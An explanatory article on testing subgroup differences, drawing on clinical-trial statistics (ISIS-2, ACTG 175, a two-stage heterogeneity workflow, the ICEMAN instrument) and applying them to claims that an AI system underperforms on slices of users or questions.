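# Testing for subgroup differences before acting on them: clinical-trial methods and claims that an AI system fails particular users

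## Why subgroup differences appear by chance

Subgroup analysis splits a study's results by some characteristic of the participants to see whether the overall result holds for all of them. Medical researchers have done this for decades, and people who test AI systems now do something very similar when they break down a system's score by kind of user or kind of question. In both fields, the analysis can reveal real and important differences, but it will also produce differences that are due only to chance. The more finely the analyst splits the data, the more of these chance differences will appear.

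The medical version starts from a randomized trial, an experiment that randomly assigns patients to a treatment or a comparison, often a placebo (a dummy pill). Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike in everything except the treatment. If their outcomes then differ by more than chance would explain, the treatment is the likely reason. The difference in outcome is called the treatment effect.

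The Second International Study of Infarct Survival (ISIS-2) was a trial of this kind. Between 1985 and 1987, doctors at 417 hospitals enrolled 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. Half were assigned to take aspirin every day for a month, and the other half a placebo. The trial also tested streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug. *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) reports 804 deaths from vascular causes within five weeks among the 8,587 patients on aspirin (9.4%), and 1,016 among the 8,600 on placebo (11.8%). Aspirin therefore cut the odds of death (the number who die divided by the number who don't) by 23%.

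A subgroup is a set of trial patients who share a characteristic that doctors recorded before treatment, such as being over 65. Doctors care about subgroups because a drug that helps on average may do nothing for some patients or harm them.

An AI evaluation is closer to an exam. The evaluator gives the system a fixed set of questions or tasks, marks each answer by a fixed rule, and reports the share of correct answers as the overall score. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *New Report* (2026), distinguishes between reading this score as performance on exactly these questions and reading it as an estimate of performance on the much larger population of similar questions. Most people who read a score want the estimate. For that purpose, the questions are a sample, like the patients in a trial, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score.

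A slice is a set of evaluation examples, or of users, that share a property. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) gave a language model 160 questions that it could answer by looking up codes in linked tables, and it got 102 right. It failed 65% of the questions that needed a chain of three lookups and 7.5% of the rest. In *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) describe a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Its average loss, a measure of error, was 0.35 over all 30,000 people but 0.56 over the roughly 400 with doctorates.

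A gap of 57 percentage points on 160 questions is convincing without much statistical analysis, but gaps of five or ten points need more careful testing because they could be due to chance.

### The vocabulary of chance

Suppose a very large test has precisely measured a system's overall failure rate at 20%, and the system fails on 15 of 50 questions (30%) from non-native speakers. The null hypothesis is that there is no real difference, so the true failure rate for non-native speakers is also 20%. If so, 50 questions would still produce 15 or more failures about 6% of the time. This 6% is the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis and the calculation's other assumptions were true. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less, so this result is not quite significant.

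A false positive is a significant result where no real difference exists. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size when there is one. If the true failure rate for non-native speakers were 30%, a test of 50 questions would detect the ten-point gap only about 43% of the time. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that would capture the true value 95% of the time over many valid repetitions. Here it runs from about 19% to 44%, so the data are compatible with no gap and also with a failure rate twice the normal one.

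These definitions are easy to get wrong. A p-value of 0.06 does not mean the null hypothesis has a 6% chance of being true, and the 5% threshold does not mean only 5% of significant findings are mistaken. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found such misreadings in every group, including people with substantial statistical training.

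Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the calculation of a p-value assumes nobody picked the result for presentation because its p-value was small. This assumption matters more than the others for subgroups, because anyone who looks through a long list of them and writes up the worst one violates it.

### The arithmetic of many looks

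Take a system that performs equally well everywhere, and test it on several slices at the 0.05 threshold. Each test has a 0.95 chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all *m* of them find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself *m* times, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95^*m*.

The number of false positives to expect is simpler still: 0.05 × *m*.

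| Tests, with no real difference anywhere | Chance of at least one false positive | Expected number of false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 8 | 34% | 0.4 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 50 | 92% | 2.5 |
| 240 | over 99.99% | 12 |

Slices often overlap, so their tests are rarely independent and the middle column is only a guide. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives an example that compares whole models instead of slices. Four models make six pairs, for which the formula gives 26%, but the figure in simulation was about 19% because each model appears in three of the pairs. The right-hand column is correct however much the tests overlap, provided each has a 5% error rate. Twenty tests of true null hypotheses then produce one false positive on average.

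The same thing happens whenever researchers run many analyses on one dataset. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns drug companies that the chance of a false conclusion about at least one outcome grows with the number of outcomes a trial measures.

Statisticians have two main ways of measuring false positives across many tests. The family-wise error rate (FWER), shown in the middle column of the table, is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the findings reported. If an audit holds its FDR to 10% and lists 40 failing slices, about four of them may well be spurious. In *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies*, a tutorial for clinical researchers, Xi, Huang and Wang (2026) call for controlling the FWER in confirmatory studies and consider the FDR often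 the better choice in exploratory ones. Making each test stricter can keep both rates down, but it reduces the power to detect real differences.

### Crossed slices

A few attributes can produce far more than twenty slices. Two sexes, five age bands, six regions and four languages, fully crossed, make 2 × 5 × 6 × 4 = 240 cells. Including broader slices, such as all women, or women over 65 in any region, brings the total to 629. One more yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of cells and halves the average number of examples in each.

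Suppose an evaluation asks ten questions in each of those 240 cells, 2,400 in all, and the AI system fails on 20% of questions whoever asks them. By chance alone, about eight cells will show a failure rate of 50% or more, and about 26 will show no failures. A report listing the eight worst cells would appear to show serious bias, even though the differences were all due to chance. Small cells also make real problems hard to detect. With ten questions in a cell, a test has about a 15% chance of detecting a true failure rate of 30%, compared with 43% with fifty questions.

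In real data sets, some combinations of attributes are common and others hardly occur. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a software toolbox for checking medical imaging models, lets the user set a minimum group size for this reason, and cap the number of attributes that may be combined. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) reports an audit of a clinical prediction system in which statistical power fell sharply as subgroups became more specific.

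Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, wrote 10,000 fictional Indian personas with six attributes, including caste, religion and gender identity, and asked language models to fill in questionnaires about each one. They crossed the attributes only two at a time and dropped every combination with fewer than 50 personas. This left 738 combinations, so at an uncorrected 0.05 threshold they could expect about 37 false positives per model if there were no real differences. Even with 10,000 personas, the main test had too little data to detect a joint effect of caste and class beyond the sum of their separate effects. The researchers found this effect, in 12 of 13 models, only when they changed a persona's caste and class and kept the rest of it the same.

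### Aspirin and the signs of the zodiac

In the best-known demonstration of the problem, the ISIS-2 investigators divided their patients by astrological birth sign and looked at the effect of aspirin in each of the twelve groups. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011), a short article by a statistician at the Oxford unit that coordinated the trial, explains that they picked the signs with the least promising results, Libra and Gemini, and pooled them. Among those patients there were 150 deaths on aspirin and 147 on placebo, so aspirin appeared useless or slightly harmful. Among everyone else there were 654 deaths on aspirin and 869 on placebo. At the other extreme, aspirin seemed to halve mortality for people born under Capricorn.

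In the original paper, the effect for Gemini and Libra is a 9% increase in the odds of death (standard deviation 13), and for the other signs it is a 28% reduction (standard deviation 5). The difference between the two is close to three times its standard error. But the investigators chose Gemini and Libra after seeing the results, as the worst of the 66 possible pairs of signs, and this selection weakens the evidence for a real difference. A reader who saw only those two rows, and did not know what the groups were, would have fair statistical grounds for thinking the difference real.

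They included the analysis as a warning. They argued that researchers who examine many subgroups in a trial with a clearly positive overall result should expect some subgroups to show no benefit, even though the treatment works in them. The best estimate of aspirin's effect in a Gemini is therefore based on the result in all the patients, with very little weight given to the result in Geminis.

It is easy to accept that aspirin's apparent failure in Geminis was due to chance, because hardly anyone has a theory of why star signs should matter. Chance is harder to accept as an explanation for differences between medical subgroups. In the same trial, aspirin also seemed not to help diabetics or people who had already had a heart attack, and a cardiologist could probably think of a mechanism for either result. The ISIS-2 investigators noted that these two differences were about as large as the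 astrological one. They did not believe either difference was real, partly because aspirin clearly reduced further heart attacks among patients who had already had one (38 of 1,454 on aspirin, 66 of 1,483 on placebo).

Chance can exaggerate a benefit as easily as hide one. The Early Breast Cancer Trialists' Collaborative Group reports in *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"* that in the earlier ISIS-1 trial, the drug atenolol cut deaths in the first two days after a heart attack by 30% overall and by 71% among people born under Leo. Over the whole first week, the only star sign with a significant benefit was Scorpio.

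### Reporting, claiming and acting

Trial statisticians learned from episodes like these to test whether patients really differ in their response before choosing treatments by subgroup. Xi and colleagues base their whole procedure on that order. Should a claim that an AI system fails on a slice have to pass such a test before anyone acts on it?

Whether a subgroup difference should first pass a statistical test depends on whether it is being reported, generalized or acted on. "The system failed 15 of 50 questions from non-native speakers" describes what happened and is true whatever the p-value. There is little reason to withhold it if the report includes the total of 50 and the number of other subgroups examined. "The system fails non-native speakers more often" is a claim that extends to people who were not in the test, and chance is a serious alternative explanation for the difference.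 A sensible choice between withdrawing the system, retraining it, warning its users and collecting another 500 questions depends on the consequences of each action if the claim is wrong, and of waiting if it is right.

Significance testing has never separated weighing evidence from deciding how to act very well. Lytsy and colleagues trace this to the method's founders. Ronald Fisher used the p-value to measure evidence in a particular case, whereas Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a rule of behaviour that would limit errors in the long run, and standard practice combines the two approaches. Greenland and colleagues argue that a test should never be the only input to a decision.

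Wrongly withholding a treatment can do far more harm than wrongly giving it. The ISIS-2 investigators estimated that giving streptokinase to patients it could not help might cause one or two unnecessary deaths per thousand, while withholding streptokinase and aspirin from patients they could help might lead to about fifty. Regulators have wrongly withheld treatment. A trial published in 1978 tested aspirin to prevent strokes in people who had recently had a transient ischaemic attack, or mini-stroke. Only 179 of its 585 patients were women, and the subgroup analysis suggested that aspirin did not work for them. According to *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses*, the FDA then approved the treatment for men only, and did not include women until 1998.

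## The two-stage workflow: test for differences, then choose a treatment rule

The tutorial by Xi and colleagues combines two kinds of analysis that are usually done separately: statistical tests for subgroup differences, and machine-learning models that predict how much each patient would gain from treatment. Analysts run the tests first. If they find no credible difference, they record that and stop. Otherwise, they learn a rule for whom to treat and check whether following it would improve outcomes. Whether people who evaluate AI systems should use the same order depends partly on what it achieves in trials.

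This two-stage order predates the tutorial. *A simulation study on estimating biomarker–treatment interaction effects in randomized trials* recommends that researchers first establish an interaction, meaning a treatment effect that differs between patients with different characteristics, and only then work out decision rules. *An individualized decision between physical therapy or surgery*, an analysis of patients with worn knee cartilage, used the same order with a looser threshold for an interaction, a p-value below 0.1. The researchers then analyzed how well the characteristics that met this threshold would guide the choice of treatment, and concluded that none could.

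### Stage 1: do effects differ?

Every patient in a trial has two possible outcomes, one with the treatment and one without it, and the trial reveals only one of them. Nobody can therefore observe the effect on a single patient. Researchers can estimate the average effect among patients who share certain characteristics, which they call the conditional average treatment effect (CATE). If Y(1) is the outcome with treatment, Y(0) the outcome without it, and X the characteristics that doctors recorded at the start, then

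τ(x) = E{Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x},

where E stands for the average and the vertical bar for "among patients with". If 60% of women aged 50 recover on a drug and 50% recover without it, their τ is 0.10.

The workflow also needs a margin, δ, which is the smallest effect that would make the treatment worthwhile given its side effects, its burden and the alternatives. Xi and colleagues want analysts to fix it before they see the data. Stage 1 then tests one or more of three null hypotheses:

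- **Option A, no heterogeneity.** τ(x) is the same for everyone. One "omnibus" test covers all the characteristics together, by checking whether a model that lets the effect vary with them fits the outcomes better than a model that does not.
- **Option B, no subgroup with a worthwhile benefit.** No patients have an effect above the margin, or P{τ(X) > δ} = 0.
- **Option C, no prespecified interaction.** The effect does not vary with a few characteristics that the analysts named in advance.

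Option B is an odd member of this list because its null hypothesis can be false even when there is no heterogeneity. Suppose a drug raises everyone's chance of recovery by exactly ten percentage points, and the margin is three. The null hypothesis is false because every patient benefits by more than the margin. A powerful test would reject it, and the workflow would move on to choosing a treatment rule, although there would be nothing to personalize.

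Stage 1 can involve several tests, so the analysts decide in advance how to divide the allowed error rate, usually 5%, among them. They might assign part to the omnibus test, part to the named interactions (with Holm's correction for multiple tests), and part to a set of possible margins (with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction). The analysis moves to Stage 2 if any test rejects its null hypothesis within its share of the error rate. For Option B, that test must concern a single margin that the analysts chose beforehand. If nothing is significant, or if almost no patients seem to exceed any relevant margin, the analysis ends at Stage 1.

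The tutorial warns against reading a non-significant test as proof that effects are the same. But under the two-stage workflow, nobody looks for a better treatment rule after a non-significant test, whether the effects are the same or the trial was too small to detect a difference.

### Stage 2: is there a better rule?

A treatment rule, or policy, determines which patients to treat based on their characteristics. Here the rule is to treat a patient if their estimated effect exceeds a threshold *t*. Xi and colleagues estimate the effects with a causal forest, which averages many decision trees that each sort patients into groups with different apparent effects. The analysts choose the threshold that seems to work best in the data, while the margin, which defines what counts as a benefit, stays fixed.

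A flexible model will look better than it is if the analysts test it on the patients used to build it. Cross-fitting avoids this. The analysts split the patients into groups called folds. With five folds, they build the models on four and make predictions for the fifth. They repeat this for each fold, so every patient has a prediction from models built without that patient's outcome.

The policy value is the average outcome that would result if everyone received what the rule recommends:

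V(π) = E{Y(π(X))},

where π(X) is the recommendation for a patient with characteristics X. Only some patients in the trial happened to receive the treatment that the rule would have given them. The doubly robust estimate therefore starts from a model's predicted outcome under the recommended treatment, for everyone. For the patients who actually received that treatment, it adds the amount by which the prediction missed, scaled up so that they also stand in for the others:

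V̂(π) = average of { μ̂ + M × (Y − μ̂) / p }.

Here μ̂ is the predicted outcome under the recommended treatment, M is 1 for patients who received that treatment and 0 for the rest, and p is the probability of receiving it. In a trial that randomizes half the patients to each arm, p is 0.5, so each prediction error counts double. The method is called "doubly robust" because errors in the predictions do little harm if the treatment probabilities are right, and vice versa. In a randomized trial, the probabilities are known.

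A high policy value does not by itself justify a personalized rule, because treating everyone might do just as well. The value gain compares the rule with the better of the two uniform policies:

ΔV = V̂(rule) − max{V̂(treat all), V̂(treat none)}.

Suppose half the patients gain ten percentage points from a drug and the other half gain two. The effects differ, but treating everyone is still best, so the value gain is zero. If the other half lose four points instead, treating everyone gains an average of three points across all patients, and treating only the first half gains five. The value gain is then two points, or 0.02.

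Statisticians call an interaction quantitative when a treatment's effect differs between patients only in size, and qualitative when the treatment helps some patients and harms others. (The tutorial's section on methods swaps these two definitions.) *Nonparametric tests of treatment effect homogeneity for policy-makers* (Dukes, Stensrud and colleagues, 2024) shows that treating patients differently can beat the better uniform policy only if the interaction is qualitative. A quantitative interaction gives no reason to treat patients differently unless treatment has drawbacks that the outcome doesn't measure. Options A and C test for any difference, so a trial can pass the gate because of an interaction that could never produce a value gain.

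The last part of Stage 2 is a limit on harm. The analysts choose a tolerance, such as 10%, for the share of treated patients whose effect is at or below the margin:

P{τ(X) ≤ δ | treated under the rule} ≤ 0.10.

Among the thresholds that meet this limit, they pick the one that captures the most benefit. Since they cannot observe any patient's τ, they replace it with a "pseudo-outcome", which takes the predicted effect for that patient and corrects it with the outcome that actually occurred:

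pseudo-outcome = μ̂₁ − μ̂₀ + A(Y − μ̂₁)/e − (1 − A)(Y − μ̂₀)/(1 − e).

Here μ̂₁ and μ̂₀ are the predicted outcomes with and without treatment, A is 1 for treated patients and 0 for untreated ones, and e is the probability of treatment. A patient counts as harmed if their pseudo-outcome is at or below the margin.

### The simulated trials

To demonstrate the workflow, Xi and colleagues simulated 200 trials in each of three scenarios. Each trial had 2,000 patients, half of them treated, with a good or bad outcome and three characteristics recorded for each patient. One characteristic, a biomarker, could change the treatment's effect. In the scenario without heterogeneity, the treatment raised the log-odds of a good outcome by the same amount for everyone, increasing the probability of a good outcome by about nine percentage points on average. In the other two, the effect increased with the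 biomarker, gently in one and steeply in the other. The margin was 0.03.

The simulation's published parameters also let us calculate how many patients the treatment really harms and how much an ideal rule could gain. The second and fourth columns below give these results, and the other figures come from the tutorial.

| Heterogeneity | Patients with a negative effect | Trials that passed the gate | Best possible value gain | Reported value gain |
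|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8.5% | 0 | 0.002 |
| Weak | 57% | 65% | about 0.02 | 0.017 |
| Strong | 52% | 100% | about 0.055 | 0.056 |

The tutorial describes the treatment effect in the weak scenario as one that "remains positive for most patients", but under the listed parameters the treatment makes 57% of patients worse off. The average effect is close to zero, so neither treating everyone nor treating no one works well.

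In the simulation, the gate opened if either an omnibus test or a set of three interaction tests with Holm's correction was significant at the 5% level. It opened in 17 of the 200 trials without heterogeneity (8.5%). The two tests' false positives overlap heavily because both examine the same interactions in the same patients, so for three unrelated characteristics the combined false-positive rate should be only about 6.5% in large samples.

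The rest of the excess is probably simulation error. With only 200 trials, the standard error of the 8.5% is about two percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5% to 13%. Xi and colleagues call the result moderate but controlled. If they had followed their own advice on error budgets and given each test 2.5%, the true rate would have stayed at or below 5%.

### Does the gate help?

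The value gains rise with heterogeneity, as expected. They do not measure the benefit of making Stage 2 depend on the Stage 1 result, because the simulation has no comparison arm in which Stage 2 always runs.

In the scenario without heterogeneity, the tutorial reports that the value gain was essentially zero even in the trials that passed the gate by mistake. A gate should help in this scenario by stopping analysts from personalizing on noise, but stage 2 has its own protection because it compares the learned rule with treating everyone. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) also compares learned rules with treat-all policies, using held-out data and many resampled versions of the dataset. If treat-all does better, the paper takes this as a sign that a fixed decision may be better.

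This protection may be weaker than it appears from the 0.002. Every patient in that scenario benefits from treatment, so no rule can beat treating everyone, and any positive gain must be estimation error. The procedure tries many thresholds, picks the one with the highest estimated value, and reports that same estimate. If treating all and treating none are among the candidates, as the tutorial recommends, the estimated gain can never be negative, even when the true gain is. A rule that left out a tenth of the patients would lose almost one percentage point of good outcomes, and the published figures would not show the loss. A simulation that ran Stage 2 in all 200 trials and calculated each rule's true value from the known parameters would show how often such losses occur and how many the Stage 1 test prevents.

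In the weak scenario, the gate stopped 35% of the trials, and the patients in each of those missed a possible gain of about 0.02. If the reported average of 0.017 covers only the trials that passed, the average over all 200 is about 0.011.

Eckert and Vach (2019), in *Constructing treatment selection rules based on an estimated treatment effect function*, measured true gains in simulated trials of 1,500 patients. They built a rule only after a significant interaction test, so they did not measure the benefit of requiring that test, but they compared more and less cautious ways of building the rule. The simplest rule treated everyone whose estimated effect was positive. The strictest treated only patients for whom a 95% confidence band, drawn to cover the whole curve of effects at once, lay above zero. In a scenario where relatively few patients benefited, the strictest rule achieved less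 than half the gain of the simplest rule, which came within about 15% of the best possible gain. The stricter rules treated fewer patients who would not benefit, as intended, but they also missed many who would.

### The harm limit

No threshold met the 10% limit on harm in any of the three scenarios. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the data and the limit, since no threshold can satisfy the rule if more than 10% of treated patients truly fail to benefit.

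All three scenarios have a treatment rule that would meet the limit, so the problem lies in the pseudo-outcomes. Under the parameters of the scenario without heterogeneity, fewer than one patient in a thousand has an effect below the margin, so treating everyone would easily meet the limit. In the other two scenarios, treating only patients with a high enough biomarker would also meet it.

Take a typical patient without heterogeneity, who has a 39% chance of a good outcome without treatment and a 49% chance with it. Even if the models predict both chances perfectly, the pseudo-outcome can take only four values:

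| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 1.12 | −0.88 |
| Untreated | −1.12 | 0.88 |

Weighted by how often each case occurs, these values average 0.10, the true effect, so pseudo-outcomes are useful for estimating averages over many patients. But no single value is close to 0.10, and 45% of patients have a negative value. Under the harm rule, all of these patients count as harmed, including every untreated patient who did well.

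With a good-or-bad outcome and equal randomization, the apparent harm rate is

(1 − average effect) / 2.

To bring the apparent harm rate down to 10%, the average effect among the treated would have to be 0.80, as with a drug that raised the recovery rate from 10% to 90%. In the strong scenario, even patients near the most favourable biomarker values gain only about 26 percentage points, which gives an apparent harm rate of 37%. The lowest rate in the tutorial's example trial was 38.9%. The rule was measuring the randomness of individual outcomes, and a better learning algorithm would not have helped. Averaging pseudo-outcomes over groups of patients with similar predicted effects, then checking which groups fall below the margin, would cancel much of this noise.

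A stricter measure of harm is the share of people who would do well without the treatment but badly with it. *What's the Harm?* (2022) explains that even a randomized experiment can only put bounds on this share. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) gives the lower bound as the average of max{0, μ₀ − μ₁} and the upper bound as the average of min{μ₀, 1 − μ₁}, where μ₀ and μ₁ are the chances of a good outcome without and with treatment. For the scenario without heterogeneity, the bounds are zero and about a third. A larger trial would not narrow that range, so no trial could verify a 10% limit on this kind of harm there either.

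### A trial of HIV drugs

Xi and colleagues also applied the workflow to a real trial, AIDS Clinical Trials Group Study 175 (ACTG 175). Its patients had HIV and between 200 and 500 CD4 cells (the immune cells the virus attacks) per cubic millimetre of blood. According to *Isotonic subgroup selection* (2023), one of the trial's original aims was to find out whether treatment effects depended on earlier exposure to HIV drugs.

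The tutorial uses three of the trial's four arms, comparing zidovudine alone with zidovudine plus either didanosine or zalcitabine. It covers 1,578 patients with 16 recorded characteristics, and the good outcome is going 96 weeks without an event such as AIDS or death.

The omnibus test gave a p-value of 0.002, well below the threshold for moving to the second stage. The analysts had named two interactions in advance. The interaction with CD4 count was not significant, but the one with the Karnofsky score, a rating of how well a patient can manage everyday activities, had a corrected p-value of 0.015. Patients with poor scores seemed to do worse on the combinations, and those with better scores modestly better.

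In stage 2, ranking patients by predicted benefit was barely better than ordering them at random. The estimated policy value was highest at the lowest threshold the analysts considered and fell steadily as they raised it, so the best rule was to give nearly everyone a combination. Again, no threshold met the harm rule, and the apparent harm rate was 32% to 34% throughout. That figure is no more informative than it was in the simulation, because it counts everyone who stayed well on zidovudine alone as harmed. The tutorial concludes that heterogeneity is necessary but not sufficient for personalized treatment, and recommends a uniform strategy for this comparison.

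The recommendation is sensible, but the evidence for real heterogeneity is weaker than a p-value of 0.002 suggests. Dukes and colleagues analysed 1,938 patients from the same trial, comparing zidovudine alone with all three other arms, and looked at weight, age and CD4 count. Weight alone showed modest evidence of a quantitative interaction (p = 0.017), but a joint test of all three characteristics did not (p = 0.285), and the joint test for a qualitative interaction gave p = 0.999. *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* (2025), using 1,056 patients, identifies yet another group that seemed not to benefit from combination therapy, people who both weighed under 70.9 kg and had a low count of CD8 cells, another kind of immune cell.

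These analyses compare different treatments and include different characteristics, so they do not contradict each other outright. But they show how much the decision to proceed to the second stage depends on choices made before the test. The joint test that Dukes and colleagues used would have stopped the workflow at the first stage, although the patients would have received the same treatment either way.

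A real difference in treatment effects can be useless for choosing whom to treat. The treatment may help everyone, but by different amounts. It may harm so few patients that excluding them hardly changes the average outcome, a possibility Dukes and colleagues raise about small subgroups with sharply different effects. Or the difference may be large enough to detect across a whole trial but too small for a model to identify which patients should be treated differently. Any of these could explain the ACTG 175 result. Xi and colleagues report no confidence interval for the value gain in this trial, so a small gain from personalizing treatment remains possible.

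### Testing the gain directly

Analysts who care about the value gain could test for it directly. In *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, Li and Brunskill (2026) test the null hypothesis that the best personalized rule does no better than the best single treatment. They learn both from one part of the data, estimate the difference between them on another part, and average the results over many random splits. This gives a confidence interval for the gain as well as a p-value.

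They tried it on a trial of an antidepressant, a form of psychotherapy, and the two together, and found no significant gain from personalizing. Repeated splitting mattered, because a simpler method that split the same data only once would have found a significant gain in 8% of the random splits they tried. In a study of 199,517 people taking online courses, personalizing the encouragement they received raised completion by an estimated 0.18 percentage points, plus or minus 0.26. This null result rules out any sizeable gain from the kind of rule they considered.

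The test cannot fully replace Stage 1, because its mathematical guarantees assume that one treatment is best on average. Li and Brunskill say the guarantees do not yet cover treatments that tie because their effects cancel out, as when a drug helps women and harms men equally. Personalizing treatment would be most valuable in such a case, and the weak scenario in the tutorial's simulation is close to one.

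Other methods keep two stages but don't require a yes-or-no decision between them. In *A Bayesian Likely Responder Approach for the Analysis of Randomized Controlled Trials*, Deng, Siegel and Park (2025) first group patients by how well a model predicts they will do on the treatment, then estimate the effect within each group. Because the predictions are uncertain for patients near the cutoff, they repeat the sorting with many plausible versions of the model and pool the results. The final confidence interval therefore reflects uncertainty about both group membership and the effect. In simulations, it was better calibrated than an interval based on a single sorting.

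The Workflow for Assessing Treatment Effect Heterogeneity, or WATCH, drops the gate. In *WATCH*, Sechidis, Sun and colleagues (2024) present it as a way for drug companies to explore a finished trial in four steps: plan the analysis, prepare the data, explore how effects vary, and discuss the findings with experts from several disciplines. The exploration starts with an overall test of heterogeneity, much like Option A, but they insist that its p-value should not be a binary decision rule because trials are too small for that. Instead, they grade the evidence from "low" for p-values of 0.25 or more to "very strong" below 0.001, and use the grade to decide how much weight to give the later results. Xi and colleagues see the two workflows as complementary, with WATCH used to generate hypotheses that a later trial could test using theirs. The worked example in WATCH uses 500 simulated patients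 with 30 characteristics and fairly strong heterogeneity that depends on two of them. The overall p-value was 0.084, which WATCH grades as moderate evidence, but a 5% gate would have missed the heterogeneity. The exploration that followed ranked one of the two true characteristics first and the other fourth. It also found a strong interaction, due purely to chance, between the top-ranked characteristic and an unrelated one.

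## How clinical trials judge whether a subgroup difference is credible

WATCH and the two-stage workflow both rely on interaction tests, which compare a treatment's effect in one group of patients with its effect in another. Many published claims about subgroups instead rely on an invalid comparison.

### Significant in men, not significant in women

Suppose a trial estimates that a drug raises the recovery rate by 0.10 (ten percentage points) in men and by 0.04 in women. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.04, which is the typical size of its chance error. An effect is significant at the 5% level if its estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The estimate is 2.5 standard errors from zero in men (p = 0.01) and 1.0 in women (p = 0.32). The effect is therefore significant in men and not in women, but this does not show that the drug works only in men.

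Neither of those tests compares men with women. The interaction test does, because it looks at the difference between the two effects:

difference = 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06

standard error = √(0.04² + 0.04²) = 0.057

z = difference / standard error = 1.06

The standard error of the difference is larger than that of either estimate because both estimates contribute error. A z of 1.06 corresponds to a p-value of 0.29, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.05 to 0.17. The drug may work much better in men, equally well in both sexes, or slightly better in women.

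Trials often produce a significant effect in only one of two groups even when the true effect is the same in both. If the drug truly raised recovery by 0.08 in both sexes, with the same standard errors, each sex would have about a 50% chance of a significant result, so about half of all such trials would show a significant effect in exactly one sex. Testing each group separately can also hide a real difference. Effects of +0.06 in men and −0.06 in women would both be non-significant, but the difference of 0.12 would be significant (z = 2.12, p = 0.03).

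*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance for reporting randomized trials, makes the same point and recommends reporting the difference between the subgroup effects with a confidence interval. Researchers still get this wrong. Kastrati, Farina and Valz Gris (2025), in *Evaluation of reported claims of sex-based differences in treatment effects across meta-analyses*, checked 115 claims that a treatment works differently in men and women, all taken from the abstracts of meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials. Twenty-nine of the claims rested only on a significant effect in one sex and a non-significant effect in the other. Peer review does not seem to catch the error. A researcher interviewed for PsyPost's *Stunning study finds most papers claiming sex differences never actually compared the sexes* said that papers with an invalid comparison still got into highly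 ranked journals and were cited as often as papers with a valid one.

Such claims can shape later research. *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* (Sherry, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ARTIST, a trial that compared chemotherapy alone with chemotherapy plus radiotherapy after surgery for stomach cancer. The trial found no difference overall, but the p-value among patients whose cancer had spread to the lymph nodes suggested that radiotherapy might help them. The researchers had not run an interaction test. A second trial, ARTIST 2, enrolled only patients with affected lymph nodes and found no benefit from adding radiotherapy.

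### The ICEMAN instrument

An interaction test assesses the role of chance in a single comparison. It doesn't account for how many other comparisons the researchers ran or whether they had reason to expect a difference in this one. Methodologists have published checklists covering these matters since the early 1990s. Schandelmaier (2019), in *Evaluating the Credibility of Effect Modification Claims in Randomized Controlled Trials*, reports finding, when using an 11-item checklist, that some items overlapped, none had fixed answers, and there were no instructions for combining them into a verdict.

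The replacement is the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses, or ICEMAN. Effect modification is another name for an interaction, and an effect modifier is the characteristic that divides the patients, such as age. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues describe how they built the instrument in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (2020). They collected 36 candidate criteria from 150 publications, and a panel of 15, including nine experts from outside the core team, cut and merged the list. Seventeen potential users, including trial investigators and journal editors, then tested drafts on published claims, and the team interviewed them and revised the wording.

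The version for single trials has five questions, each with four possible answers.

| Question | Definitely less credible | Probably less credible, or unclear | Probably more credible | Definitely more credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers predict the direction? | No, or they predicted the opposite | Vaguely, or without a direction | Yes, but there is no protocol to prove it | Yes, in an earlier protocol |
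| Does earlier evidence support it? | It points the other way | Little, none or unclear | Some, but limited or indirect | Strong, such as a significant interaction in a related trial |
| What is the interaction p-value? | Above 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.05, or no test | 0.005 to 0.01 | 0.005 or less |
| How many modifiers did they test? | More than 10, uncorrected | 4 to 10, uncorrected, or unknown | 3 or fewer, but no protocol | 3 or fewer in a protocol, or corrected for the number |
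| If the modifier is continuous, how did they divide it? | At the point that gave the biggest difference | At a point they do not explain | At a point fixed in advance | They did not divide it |

Before answering any of these questions, the rater checks that the modifier was already fixed when the trial assigned the treatments. The manual, *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020), gives an example in which it was not. In a trial of intensive insulin therapy, the treatment seemed to increase deaths among patients who spent less than three days in intensive care and reduce them among those who stayed longer. But intensive insulin also shortened stays, so patients in the comparison group had to be healthier to leave within three days. The short-stay subgroup therefore compared sicker patients on intensive insulin with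 healthier patients in the comparison group.

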